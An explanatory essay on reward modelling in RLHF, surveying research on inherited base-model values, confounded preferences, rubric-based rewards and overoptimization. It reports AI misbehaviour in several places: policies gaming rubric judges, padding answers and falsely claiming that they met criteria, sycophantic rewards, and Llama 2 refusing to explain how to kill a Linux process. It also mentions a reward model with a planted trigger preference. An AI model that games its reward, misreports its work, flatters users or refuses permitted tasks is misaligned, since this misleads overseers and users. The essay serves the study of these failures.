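The developer's pair that had put "LOVE" and "freedom" first also kept a large gap after more than 630,000 comparisons. But the developer had used a method designed to preserve the base model's ability to generate text, which may have preserved its values as well. This pair is the most vivid example in the two papers, but it may therefore show a larger effect than ordinary reward training would produce.

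### From one word to a trained policy

Users rarely ask a chatbot to name the greatest thing ever in one word, and a policy in training is rewarded for whole answers to ordinary requests. For most of those requests, differences in accuracy or clarity probably affect the score more than any leaning towards freedom or love. Christian and colleagues also searched for longer high-scoring answers by swapping tokens one at a time to raise the score. One result for "What is the best thing ever?" was a garbled sentence praising "authentic Love". But they describe running this search on a Gemma-based reward model, so it does not show whether a Llama-based one would favour different long answers.

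A difference in reward can also produce a smaller difference in the policy. *Behavioral Canaries* (2026) describes a reward model with a planted preference for a particular kind of response whenever the accompanying document contained a trigger. The reward model's bias measured 0.48 and 0.53 on two datasets. The policies trained with it had a bias of about 0.08 and 0.12, or 17% to 23% as large. With a smaller β, the policies would presumably pick up more of the bias.

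There is better evidence that a reward model's pretraining can affect the policy, though not specifically its values. Eisenstein and colleagues compared reward models that differed only in the random seeds used to train them. As reinforcement learning went on, the reward models agreed less about the policy's answers, especially when the KL penalty was weak. Agreement was lowest between reward models from different pretraining runs. The researchers concluded that the policy had become closely fitted to the particular reward model used to train it.

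Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models*, measured values in trained policies. They gave each policy short scenes, such as one in which someone asks how their cake tasted and the cake deserves one star. The policy chose among eight replies, such as "amazing" or "not terrible", and they used its choices to estimate how much weight it gave to being informative, being kind and appearing to be both. They trained a Qwen and a Llama model on each of two preference datasets, using both DPO and PPO.

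Policies trained on HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of human choices, gave more weight to kindness than those trained on a dataset built to reward truthfulness and following instructions. But the Qwen policies stayed more informative than the Llama ones with either dataset. The largest changes came in the first quarter of training.

All the PPO runs used the same reward model, so the lasting differences must have come from the starting policies, and these runs can't isolate what a reward model inherits. One result may reflect the reward model's influence. On a measure of how informative a speaker wants to appear, all four combinations of policy and dataset reached about the same value under PPO, while the Qwen and Llama policies continued to differ under DPO, which has no separate reward model.

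The missing experiment would train the same policy twice, using reward models that differ only in their base model, and compare the values of the two resulting policies. It would be hard to run and interpret. Malik and colleagues avoided reward models whose tokens differed from the policy's because such models are complicated to use in PPO. Even among models descended from Llama 3.1, performance dropped when the reward model and the policy had started from differently trained versions, so a change in values could be hard to separate from a general loss of quality.

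That finding also gives developers a reason to build the reward model and the policy from the same starting model. The starting model's values would then affect training in two ways, through the reward and through the KL penalty, which keeps the policy close to where it started.

### Where the comparisons are silent

The Bradley–Terry loss constrains only the differences in score between answers that raters compared. Nobody asked the raters to choose between freedom and love, so a reward model can fit their choices equally well whichever of the two it scores higher. Which one it favors depends on what the base model had already learned and on how training on other questions happened to change it. A test set drawn from the same comparisons is unlikely to reveal this preference.

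Preference datasets may contain less information about values than their size suggests. Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, examined answers on topics such as immigration and abortion in two widely used preference datasets, UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF. The preferred and rejected answers usually took much the same position and differed mainly in style, tone or length.

They then followed the positions of Llama and Qwen policies through training. The first stage, in which a model imitates example answers, changed these positions quickly. One Llama model became 38 percentage points more likely to answer neutrally on immigration after imitating real chatbot conversations. Preference training afterwards usually changed positions much less, with exceptions such as a 20-point rise in support for action on climate change under PPO. For these policies, then, many of the values that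 didn't come from raters came from the imitation data, which developers choose, and not only from pretraining.

Comparisons that split evenly on a question can leave a model's values largely unchanged, just as comparisons that never raise the question can. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained 11 copies of a Llama model to give survey answers that ranged from entirely Republican to almost entirely Democratic. They then applied DPO using comparisons that favoured each party half the time, and the copies stayed close to where they had started. By contrast, more imitation training on the same balanced mix brought them to about even.

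The formula for the optimal policy predicts the DPO result. If raters split evenly between two answers, the best-fitting reward gap is zero, and the optimal policy keeps the starting model's odds between them. A developer could therefore collect comparisons from a perfectly balanced group of people and still end up with a partisan model if the starting model was partisan. To move the most partisan copies back to the middle, Liu and colleagues needed comparisons with a clear majority for the other side. Some training sequences that included GRPO could not move them back with any mixture of comparisons.

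Developers usually choose a base model for its performance. *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* (Ahrabian, Jandaghi and colleagues, 2025) compares base models by performance and reports gains of up to 14% over the most common choice. Christian and colleagues argue that choosing a base model also means choosing values. Developers who want raters to determine those values need comparisons in which the answers disagree. Bhatia and colleagues built such a set by pairing an answer that supports a position with one that opposes it. When the supporting answers were preferred, DPO raised a Llama model's support for immigration by 53 percentage points, while PPO left it unchanged because of its KL penalty.

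## Tests of whether models infer values or surface preferences from choices

Comparisons can fail to identify a value, even one that people act on every time, if it always occurs alongside something else. *Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a patient who always picks doctors who explain the treatment options at length, even if that means a longer wait. By coincidence, all of these doctors practise family medicine. An assistant that learned what the patient cares about would recommend any doctor who explains things well, while one that learned the coincidence would recommend family doctors, including hurried ones, and steer the patient away from specialists who might suit them better.

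Suppose a reward model adds *a* points if a doctor explains things at length and *b* points if the doctor is a family doctor. In every recorded choice, the patient chose a doctor with both features over one with neither, so the reward gap is *a* + *b*. If the best-fitting gap is 3, any split of those 3 points gives the same loss. But different splits give different predictions for a choice between a specialist who explains and a family doctor who doesn't, because the gap is then *a* − *b*.

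| Points for explaining (a) | Points for family medicine (b) | Predicted chance of choosing the specialist |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 95% |
| 1.5 | 1.5 | 50% |
| 0 | 3 | 5% |

A thousand more choices of the original kind would not help to decide between these rows.

### Building the benchmark

Ashkinaze and colleagues turned this problem into a test for language models. Following the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, they define a deep value as something people want to want when they reflect on it, and a shallow preference as something they simply want. They use 11 deep values, of which six are moral duties from the philosopher W. D. Ross, such as not harming others and correcting past errors, and five are social values from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, such as respect for tradition.

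For the shallow preferences, GPT-4o generated pairs of opposites, such as formal and informal forms of address. The researchers removed duplicates and asked crowdworkers to rate the remaining 38 pairs. One group read the definitions and judged whether each pair was a matter of shallow preference or deep value. Another judged whether people would be evenly split on each pair and how widely it applied. The researchers kept 20 pairs.

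When neutral ratings were excluded, the first group classified 70% of items correctly, and 91% when the analysis included only the 20 shallow pairs the researchers had kept. The 91% figure is inflated because the researchers had used the same ratings to discard pairs that seemed too deep.

Each test describes a user's earlier choices between AI assistants. In one, a user of legal software repeatedly chooses an assistant that avoids harm and sends frequent updates over one that corrects past errors and sends few updates. The final question swaps the update frequencies, so the user must choose between avoiding harm with few updates and correcting errors with frequent ones. The model predicts which option the user would pick, and its score is the share of predictions that follow the user's value (here, avoiding harm) rather than the surface preference (frequent updates). Random guessing would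 score 0.5.

The researchers built 400 combinations of values, preferences and settings, with up to 40 earlier choices in each prompt. This gave 12,000 questions for every model.

### Scores below chance

The nine models averaged 0.30, and all scored below chance. The researchers tried two other prompts on a smaller sample of questions. In one, they asked the model to reason step by step. In the other, they told it to follow the user's underlying values wherever these conflicted with shallow preferences.

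| Model, from highest to lowest ordinary score | Told to follow the value | Ordinary prompt | Step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.37 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.36 | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 0.38 | 0.35 | 0.21 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.30 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.23 |
| GPT-4o | 0.29 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.23 |
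| GPT-4.1 | 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.19 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.27 | 0.23 | 0.21 |

The explicit instruction raised the average only to 0.33. Reasoning lowered it to 0.25, apparently because the surface features kept appearing in the models' written rationales.

Larger models did slightly worse overall, but the smaller model scored higher in only three of five comparisons between models of the same family, and the typical difference was 0.07. The value at stake mattered more than model size, with models following tradition 51% of the time and universalism, or concern for everyone's welfare, 42% of the time.

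The newest of the nine models dates from April 2025, and none belongs to the later generations that reason at length before answering. The scores are therefore weak evidence of how well current models would perform.

### No human score to compare with

Ashkinaze and colleagues also checked the test material with people. In one study, 20 participants learned which of two values a user preferred, then predicted which of two assistants the user would choose. Their predictions matched the value in 91% of 200 trials. In another, participants matched each option to the combination of value and surface preference it was meant to express, and were correct in 98% of 210 trials. Language models did about as well on these tasks, at 95% and 99%.

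These studies show that the written options express the intended values. They don't provide a human baseline, because no participants did the main task of working out the value from a list of choices. The participants who predicted choices also saw only the original pairings, in which the value and the surface preference point to the same option. People might score well above 0.30 on the main task, or they might also conclude that the user likes frequent updates.

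The value and the surface feature explain every earlier choice equally well, so a model that concludes the surface feature was responsible has not made a logical error. More choices also give it no reason to switch explanations. The scores are consistent with this account, at 0.31 with the fewest examples and 0.30 with 40. The benchmark measures which explanation a model assumes when the evidence favors neither, and these models usually assumed the surface feature.

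This assumption is sensible for some of the questions. In the legal example, the assistant that avoids harm checks information for legal risks, and the one that corrects errors checks it for inaccuracies. These two checks are hard to tell apart, but the difference in updates is obvious. Ashkinaze and colleagues accept that it is not always reasonable to predict the choice that follows the value, and suggest that differences between models may be more informative than the raw scores.

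The poor result with the explicit instruction is harder to attribute to an unclear task, because the instruction told the models what to do. The models could apply a value when someone named it, so they seem to have trouble inferring the user's value from the examples.

### From prompts to reward models

The benchmark puts the choices in a prompt and leaves the network's weights unchanged, whereas training a reward model adjusts the weights to fit the choices. *From Weights to Words* (2026) argues that these two ways of learning can generalize differently. Human ideas about what is reasonable to infer from a choice don't constrain weight updates, but a language model that has to explain a choice in words usually gives a sensible account of it. If so, a reward model could do worse than the same network reading the choices in a prompt. However, models scored lower on the benchmark when they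 wrote out their reasons, so the results don't support the idea that explaining choices in words helps.

When the training data don't separate two features, a reward model's weighting of them depends partly on its base model. The feature that is easier to read from the text gets most of the credit, as a simple linear model shows. Suppose the model's weights start at zero and it represents the doctor's specialty twice as strongly as the length of the explanation. Training then gives specialty twice the weight, and because its signal is also twice as large, specialty accounts for four-fifths of the reward gap. If the total gap is 3, the specialist who explains has only a 14% chance of being chosen.

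Real preference data are less extreme than either example. Ashkinaze and colleagues deliberately tested a worst case, in which the value and the surface feature always occur together until the final question. In a large collection of comparisons, many raters choose among many kinds of answer, and most features occur separately at least occasionally. Experiments with trained reward models are needed to determine whether a few such exceptions are enough for a model to learn the value rather than the surface feature.

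### Robots that learned the wrong reward

Robotics researchers ran such experiments before the benchmark existed. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) trained reward functions for three simulated tasks on about 52,000 comparisons each. They used a known true reward instead of people to make the choices, so they could check what the learned reward had missed. They then trained one policy on each learned reward and another on the true one.

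| Task | Learned reward's accuracy on new comparisons | Success when trained on learned reward | Success when trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding a person | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

In all three tasks, the learned reward scored the failing policy trained on it above the successful one, so the failures came from the reward, not from the policy's training.

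The case of the feeding robot closely resembles that of the assistant that recommends family doctors. In the training clips, the spoon nearly always approached the mouth from the front, so moving it toward the back of the person's head also moved it closer to the mouth. The reward function learned to favour that direction. Optimization then moved the spoon past the mouth and behind the head, where going further in that direction takes it away from the mouth. The new comparisons used to test accuracy had the same gap in coverage, so they did not reveal the problem.

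Removing irrelevant inputs, such as joint speeds, greatly improved the reaching robot but not the feeding robot. The position of the spoon matters for feeding, but the reward function had learned the wrong thing about it. A larger reward network did not reliably help, and a penalty for straying from the training data made performance worse.

These reward functions were tiny networks that took a short list of measurements as input. They had no pretraining from which to learn what people want from a spoon, whereas a language model learns a great deal about that from its pretraining. The experiments show that a learned reward can pass an ordinary accuracy test and still be badly wrong, but they don't show how often this happens with text.

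### The same test with language models

*Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (2025) applies the idea to reward models for text. It reports that simple reward models fail when the causal assumptions behind them don't hold. One cause it identifies is that users' own objectives can become entangled with other features of the data. It recommends deliberately designing some comparisons instead of relying only on choices users happen to make.

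In *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026) studied the same problem in DPO. Their post *Tie training can make DPO/RLHF-trained AIs generalize better* describes an experiment in which a 1-billion-parameter Llama model chose between two hotels for a user. In the training data, features that should matter, such as a hotel's rating, were correlated with irrelevant ones, such as its street number. After ordinary DPO, the model performed poorly on hotels where the researchers had removed or reversed the correlation.

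They also proved, for a simplified class of policies, that collecting more comparisons from the same source does not prevent irrelevant features from gaining weight. Such a feature can gain weight because preferred answers contain more of it on average, or because it is correlated with a feature that matters. Both are properties of the source, so a larger sample reproduces them.

The proof's scope depends on how people choose. If two features overlap only partly, and choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula exactly in terms of features the model can represent, standard statistics implies that unlimited data would bring the irrelevant feature's weight to zero. Human choices are unlikely to fit the formula that exactly, and real datasets are finite.

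### Comparisons that separate the explanations

The obvious remedy in the doctor example is to ask the patient to choose between a specialist who explains and a family doctor who doesn't. That one answer would be more informative than any number of further choices like the earlier ones.

Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024), in *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*, automated the search for such questions in small grid worlds. In one, an agent carries a glass of water that stops rippling when the agent stands still. Successful agents stop at the goal, so a learned reward function may reward calm water instead of reaching the goal. Their method picks the attempt whose rank would most reduce uncertainty about the reward, then places it in a complete ranking of the attempts judged so far. In a version with lava to avoid, the average return rose from 8.7 to 17.7.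 Each result comes from five runs, and the researchers call the statistical evidence "not particularly strong". Choosing informative pairs without building the ranking often did no better than ordinary training.

Moya and colleagues instead add ties, pairs that differ only in the irrelevant feature, and count each answer as the winner half the time. For the patient, a tie would be two doctors who explain equally well, one a specialist and one in family medicine. The loss on this pair is lowest when b is zero, and the original choices still require a + b to be about 3, so a rises to 3. Because ties push b toward zero, they are less likely to overshoot than counterexamples in which the unwanted feature always loses.

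In Moya, Matlia and colleagues' *Selective Tie Learning* (2026), a tie pushes the model towards indifference more strongly when the model currently gives the pair a larger reward gap, m. The push is proportional to tanh(m/2), which is zero for a pair the model already scores equally, 0.46 at a gap of 1 and 0.91 at a gap of 3. The researchers therefore suggest training on the ties with the largest gaps, which a developer can find just by scoring the answers. In tests that included large language models, choosing ties this way reduced reliance on irrelevant features about as much as random selection did, with fewer ties.

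To build a tie, however, someone must already know which feature is irrelevant. Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* that the relevant factors can be recovered from the data even without a measure of the irrelevant ones. Their guarantee assumes a particular model of how the text is generated. When two features always vary together, as in the patient's choices, any method needs an assumption or new information to determine which one matters.

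### Asking raters for their reasons

The patient could also say why they chose a doctor. Ticking "explains the options" on a list of reasons would show what mattered to them when their choices alone don't. In *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), raters select one or more reasons from a fixed list along with each choice. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (2026) also uses choices accompanied by reasons.

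Raters' stated reasons are most useful for distinguishing between features they know they care about. They are less reliable for length and formatting, since the survey answers that Chen, Zheng and Zhu analysed did not predict how much weight people gave to length. A rater who picks the longer answer may sincerely report that it was more accurate. If the stated reason conflicts with the pattern of choices, the developer has to decide which one the reward model should learn.

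## Rewards built from written principles and rubrics

A developer can write a rubric, which is a list of what makes an answer good, and have a language model check answers against it. The developer sets these criteria in advance instead of asking raters for their reasons afterwards. A rubric replaces one opaque score with several judgements that people can read, and developers can see how much each one counts.

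### How a rubric produces a reward

In *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026), Shan and Shao trace the approach to Constitutional AI, a 2022 method in which a fixed set of written principles guided a model's feedback on answers. The same principles apply to every prompt, while many newer systems use a separate rubric for each. A language model judges whether an answer meets each criterion, and the reward is a weighted sum of its judgments.

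Suppose someone asks why healthy women can become mildly anaemic in pregnancy. The criteria below are adapted from *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026), but the weights and answers are invented.

| Criterion | Weight | Short answer | Long answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| States that plasma volume rises more than red cell mass | 5 | Met | Met |
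| Advises the user to consult a healthcare provider | 2 | Not met | Met |
| Contains no medically incorrect statement | 3 | Met | Not met |

Each answer's score is the points it earned divided by the total weight, so the short answer gets (5 + 3)/10, or 0.8, and the long one gets 7/10, or 0.7. If accuracy had a weight of 1 instead of 3, the short answer would get 6/8, or 0.75, and the long one 7/8, or about 0.88. Training would then favour the answer with the medical error, even though the judge had applied every criterion correctly.

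Many developers set the weights by hand. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) recommends drawing on expert knowledge, giving factual correctness more weight than style, and including negative criteria for common or dangerous mistakes. Developers can also choose the weights that best predict which answers a judge preferred. The reward is then still learned from the judge's choices, but only through the listed criteria.

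### From a constitution to 89 weights

Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026), in *From Constitutions to Control*, fitted weights in this way using preferences from AI models. They had Claude Opus 4.7 turn Anthropic's published constitution for Claude into 329 items, each with a definition, a scoring scale and notes for the grader. Several rounds of revision split items that mixed different behaviours. For instance, an item on political balance became two, one for how fully an answer argues the left-leaning side and one for how fully it argues the right-leaning side. A single balance score could not distinguish an answer that develops both sides from one that develops neither.

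Many items rarely distinguished one answer from another in the experiments, so the researchers used 89 of them. They then followed the same procedure with three open models, Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3 14B and GPT-OSS 20B:

1. Collect several contrasting answers to each prompt.
2. Have the model score every answer on the 89 items.
3. Give the model the full constitution and ask which answer fits it best. Remove that answer and ask again, until all the answers are ranked.
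4. Find the weights that make the weighted sum of item scores best predict the rankings.

The last step uses the Plackett–Luce model, which extends the Bradley–Terry model from pairs to rankings. It treats a ranking as a series of picks from the answers that remain, where the chance of picking each answer is proportional to exp(reward).

### A positive weight on sycophancy

To detect sycophancy, Gaebler and colleagues had the grader remove the user's opinion from the prompt and get a new answer from the same model. The original answer counts as sycophantic if its verdict is closer to what the user wanted to hear than the new answer's verdict. In principle, this separates flattery from honest agreement, which counting compliments would not do because praise can be deserved. Fein and colleagues' repair could not make this distinction either.

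Claude's constitution explicitly discourages sycophancy. But when Gaebler and colleagues fitted the weights to Gemma's rankings, the weight on sycophancy was positive, so of two answers with the same scores on everything else, the more sycophantic one would get the higher reward. The weight was close to zero with Qwen's rankings and negative with GPT-OSS's.

No person ranked these answers, so human raters cannot be the direct source of the bias. They may still be an indirect source, because Gemma's training probably included human feedback, which may have influenced its rankings. The positive weight also doesn't prove that Gemma ranked answers higher for flattery itself. The 89 items overlap, so an item can gain weight because it correlates with something else that raised an answer's rank.

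The result shows that a model's preferences may not follow the written principles it is given, which weakens Shapira and colleagues' case for explicit rules.

### Changing the weights

Gaebler and colleagues could see this bias in the weight, whereas a developer using an ordinary reward model would have to discover it through testing. They corrected it by subtracting a penalty for sycophancy, and applied the same penalty when a model moved away from the user's opinion to seem independent. They then used the corrected reward to choose the best of the prepared answers to each prompt, and fine-tuned each model to imitate those choices.

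To test the result, they asked each model to rate the same text out of five, once after the user said they liked it and once after the user said they disliked it. Larger penalties substantially reduced the difference between the ratings in all three models. The effect extended to written arguments, although the training texts were only poems and mathematical solutions. Some difference remained even at the strongest penalty, partly because the grader sometimes gave the more sycophantic answer a lower sycophancy score.

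The researchers also refitted the weights under a rule that desirable behaviours could not have negative weights and undesirable ones could not have positive weights, so the rankings determined only the size of each weight. Experiments with these weights gave similar results. A rule like this keeps flattery from raising the reward, but it allows a weight of zero, so a developer who wants to discourage flattery may still have to add a penalty.

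Shifting weight between conservative and liberal arguments in the same way moved the models across a political range comparable to that of existing models, including on topics left out of training. Raising the weight on helpfulness made answers more helpful but also more harmful. The two adjustments were largely independent, although more weight on helpfulness made some of the most conservative models more liberal.

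These experiments put little optimization pressure on the reward, because the policy imitated the best of a few prepared answers and never searched for new ones that would score higher. Gaebler and colleagues leave open what would happen under reinforcement learning, where optimization could shift to behaviours that the rubric omits. That would be the bias substitution that Lamparth and colleagues described, and the theory in *Reward Bias Substitution* explicitly covers rubric-based rewards.

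### Leaving information out of the rubric

A rubric can also keep a bias out of a reward model if its criteria have no way to represent that bias. Gaebler and colleagues asked models to recommend one of two jobs to a person, one in an occupation where at least 90% of workers are women and one where at most 10% are. They varied only the person's name and pronouns. They then corrupted the preference labels by flipping from 0% to 100% of the choices that went against the gender stereotype, and fitted both ordinary and rubric-based reward models to the resulting labels.

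With ordinary reward models, more corruption led to policies that recommended stereotypical jobs more often. The bias also spread to film recommendations, which were not part of the training. Policies trained with the rubric-based reward changed little. The rubric has an item for treating similar people differently because of their demographic group, but none for which group benefits, so the weight on that item can penalize discrimination but cannot favour the stereotype.

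The comparison was somewhat uneven. The researchers fitted the rubric weights to 200 job preferences, some of them corrupted, and about 600 unaltered rankings from the other experiments. They trained the ordinary reward models further on 400 job preferences alone. Part of the rubric's stability may therefore come from the unaltered rankings.

The drawback of leaving information out is that if people value something no item describes, the reward can reflect it only through items that happen to correlate with it.

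### Longer answers that satisfy more criteria

Mahmoud and colleagues at Scale AI used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and scientific questions, with a separate rubric for each prompt. The judge during training was either GPT-OSS-120B or the cheaper, less accurate GPT-4o-mini. A panel of three stronger models, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, then checked the results.

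With the weaker judge, the policy increasingly benefited from the judge's mistakes. Among the criteria for which the judge had newly given credit at each checkpoint, the share that all three panel members rejected rose on medical questions from 39% early in training to 65%. With the stronger judge, the share stayed between 15% and 21%. The weaker judge gave credit when an answer met only half of a two-part criterion, only implied a claim, or was merely on the right topic.

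On HealthBench, a separate medical test with rubrics written by physicians, the score of the policy trained with the weaker judge again rose and then fell, climbing from 0.214 to 0.293 before slipping to 0.277. The policy trained with the stronger judge finished at 0.316.

A better judge did not solve the other problem, which lay in the rubrics. When the panel used the rubrics to compare medical answers, it preferred the policy trained with the stronger judge to the original model on 85.8% of prompts. Without the rubrics, it preferred the original model on 78.4%. The panel's ratings without the rubrics, on a scale from 1 to 7, were:

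| Quality | Original model | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The average answer grew from 2,086 characters to 5,778. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest this happened because the rubrics mostly reward adding things. They classified nearly 13,000 criteria and found that 90.2% of the weight went to the presence of facts, disclaimers or stylistic features, and only 8.6% to accuracy and the absence of unwanted content. It is easier to list the facts an answer should contain than all the ways it could mislead. During training, the share of presence criteria that the policy met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of accuracy and absence criteria it met fell slightly, from 51.6% to 49.6%.

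Answers that met more of the presence criteria contained more false claims because they were longer and made more claims overall. The proportion of claims that were false did not rise with the number of criteria met.

This matters for interpreting the panel's verdict, because the panel scored factual correctness by the number of errors. Its instructions also required a long list with several errors to score below a shorter, fully accurate answer. Different instructions might have reduced the panel's preference for the original model, but they probably would not account for the large fall in conciseness. No people judged the final answers, and the researchers ran each configuration only once. They also did not train a policy on rebalanced rubrics, so the evidence that the weights caused the extra length is correlational.

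Still, the experiment produced much longer answers without a reward model trained on human comparisons. The rubrics came from a collection another group had generated automatically, so this fault can arise without raters who prefer detail.

### Attempts to make rubrics harder to exploit

*Rubric Dropout* (2026) found that as a policy was optimized against a rubric-based reward, quality rose and then fell, the same pattern Gao and colleagues had measured for learned reward models. To counter this, it hides some of the criteria at each training step, so that the policy never trains on the same rubric twice. *RubricArmor* (2026) instead tries to fix defects in the rubrics before training.

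A policy can also get a high score by claiming that its answer satisfies the rubric. In *OPD Before RL* (2026), a policy made such claims increasingly often, even when its answers lacked the explanation that the rubric required. A search for these claims flagged 3,082 of 4,096 answers from one stage of training. The researchers had a judge regrade the flagged answers, quoting the text that supported each content criterion before giving credit for it.

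*A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* argues that training is robust to erroneous rewards from imperfect judges. This need not conflict with the results from Scale AI. Random mistakes mostly weaken the training signal, while the mistakes Mahmoud and colleagues found followed patterns that a policy could learn.

### How far developers have moved

Some developers now use rubrics for tasks that a program cannot check. For *Kimi K2* (2025), the Chinese company Moonshot AI had the model compare its own answers using three sets of rubrics. One set described the company's core values for its assistant, another was meant to prevent reward hacking, and a third, written by staff, covered particular kinds of instruction. The model could weigh the rubrics against its own "internal priors", except for any that were made mandatory.

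This process still used comparisons. Moonshot first trained the model to judge answers on a mix of public and private preference datasets, then refined its judgement on tasks with checkable answers. Moonshot also penalized answers that exceeded a length limit and added a check for false claims of having followed instructions.

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) replaced conventional reward models that output a single number. For tasks that are hard to check, it used rubric-guided data and had the policy itself act as the judge, training it to judge and answer together. The paper reports that this needed only a minimal set of human annotations and describes the scoring as highly robust, but a model that grades its own answers may overlook the errors it made in writing them.

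OpenAI researchers have also used rubrics to inspect learned reward models. *Interpreting Black Box Reward Models* (Sodhi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes models trained on millions of human judgements as the main mechanism in RLHF. Its method, ARGO, turns such a model into a readable rubric, which could help developers find an unwanted preference before they use the model to train a policy.

### Who chooses the criteria

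Rubrics transfer decisions from raters to whoever writes the criteria and sets the weights. In the experiments by Gaebler and colleagues, Anthropic wrote the principles, Claude turned them into items, and three other models supplied the preferences that determined the initial weights. The researchers could then move a model's politics in either direction, but their method did not identify the right position. They acknowledge that neither a constitution nor preference data can determine whose values a model should reflect.

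These decisions are easier to challenge when the developer publishes the rubric's weights. A critic can object to a rubric that gives 8.6% of its weight to accuracy and avoiding unwanted content, but might not notice the same priority inside an ordinary reward model.

Ordinary comparisons can still reveal what a rubric's writers forgot. The decline in the medical answers became clear only when the panel compared them without the rubrics. Developers could ask people to compare answers from before and after training in the same way, even if they don't use those choices in the reward.

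## Engineering faults or shallow values: the cases compared

The table shows the different stages of training at which the faults in the nine cases arose, how far anyone has repaired each one, and which sense of "shallow" it bears on. Learned values would be shallow if they rested on surface features, recorded momentary approval, or failed to carry over when familiar correlations no longer hold.

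| Case | Where the fault arose | Repaired? | Sense of "shallow" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overoptimization | Fitting the reward model, then optimization | Larger reward models, more data and early stopping limit it | Failing to carry over |
| Preference for long answers | Fitting, which exaggerated a mild preference among raters | Partly, though several newer reward models penalize padding | Surface features |
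| Length penalty that raised confidence | The penalty, combined with optimization | No, though a weaker penalty did less damage | Surface features |
| Agreement with the user | Raters, earlier training and optimization | Corrections for reward models remain largely untested in training | Momentary approval |
| ChatGPT's flattery and goblins | The mix of reward signals (flattery) and a reward for playfulness (goblins) | GPT-5 flattered less, but OpenAI has published no figures for goblins after its repairs | Momentary approval (flattery), surface features (goblins) |
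| Jargon, vagueness and formatting | Mainly fitting | Retraining reduced the bias towards jargon and vagueness | Surface features |
| Values from the base model | The base model | More comparisons narrowed the gap without closing it | None directly, because nobody asked the raters |
| Confounded choices | Comparisons in which two features always occurred together | In small experiments, with better-chosen comparisons | Surface features, failing to carry over |
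| Rubric-based rewards | The criteria, the judge's errors and optimization | A better judge made fewer errors, but the answers were still too long | Surface features |

Raters were a main source of the fault in only two cases, agreement with the user and ChatGPT's flattery. In the other cases, the reward model usually exaggerated a mild preference, or another part of the training introduced the problem. This favours the view that the failures are engineering faults. But in no case has someone outside the company confirmed a complete repair in a deployed system.

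Researchers mostly study reward models where they suspect a problem, so the cases are not a representative sample. Most of the experiments used models far smaller than those companies deploy. The table therefore shows where reward models can fail, but not how often they do.

### Faults that developers can find and reduce

Lambert, whose course covers the engineering side of RLHF, accepts that "optimizing a proxy hard enough always breaks it". Lambert distinguishes this from overfitting, in which a model memorizes its training examples and does worse on new ones. An overoptimized policy has become better at earning reward, even on new prompts, but the reward no longer tracks what users want. Lambert calls this a problem of measurement, and developers can improve how they measure what users want.

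The lecture takes its list of three sources of error from John Schulman, who worked on the overoptimization experiments. The reward model may be unable to fit people's preferences exactly, it may overfit the comparisons it has, or training may optimize the policy too much against it. The obvious remedies are, respectively, a better reward model, more data, and less optimization. But the list leaves out the possibility that people's preferences are themselves a poor guide to what the policy should do.

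Lambert gives an example of a fault that soon faded. In 2023, Meta's Llama 2 Chat refused to explain how to "kill" a Linux process, which means stopping a running program. The model replied that it could not help to harm "Linux processes or any other living being". People blamed RLHF, but Lambert blames an overly cautious period of development, when safety was one of the few things that developers could steer with RLHF.

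Critics at the time also dismissed RLHF as "just style transfer", meaning it changed how answers looked without making the model more capable. Lambert replies that a clear style is useful in itself. In the open training recipe Tülu 3, training on preferences also improved mathematics, coding and instruction following. Lambert concludes in the lecture that RLHF earned its bad reputation, but that "the same tools, used carefully, are now central to modern post-training".

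Careful use of a reward model includes checking the policy against something other than the reward. The developers of the open model Olmo 3 released a version that did better in mathematics, coding and reasoning, rather than the versions that scored highest with AI judges of chat. OpenAI's accounts of flattery and goblins also support the engineering view, since the company found a plausible cause for each and changed its training.

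One of Lambert's own examples shows the limits of this approach. When Meta launched Llama 4 in April 2025, it advertised second place on Chatbot Arena. That rank belonged to an experimental version tuned for the site's voters, which gave long, enthusiastic answers full of emoji. The version Meta released ranked far lower. Real people had voted for the experimental version, so it had not exploited an error in a reward model. Predicting their votes more accurately would only have helped Meta build more models like it.

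### Limits that better practice would not remove

The structural view holds that comparisons record what people approve of, given the time and knowledge they have, and that training exploits the difference between approval and quality. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) tries to separate such problems from ordinary faults. It calls a problem tractable if better methods could address it within RLHF, and fundamental if overcoming it would take a method that is no longer RLHF.

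Their classification lists more problems as tractable than the title suggests. These include mistakes that raters make because they are rushed or inattentive, unrepresentative raters, raters with harmful opinions, and raters who can't see all the relevant information. Developers can select raters more carefully, pay them for their time and show them more information.

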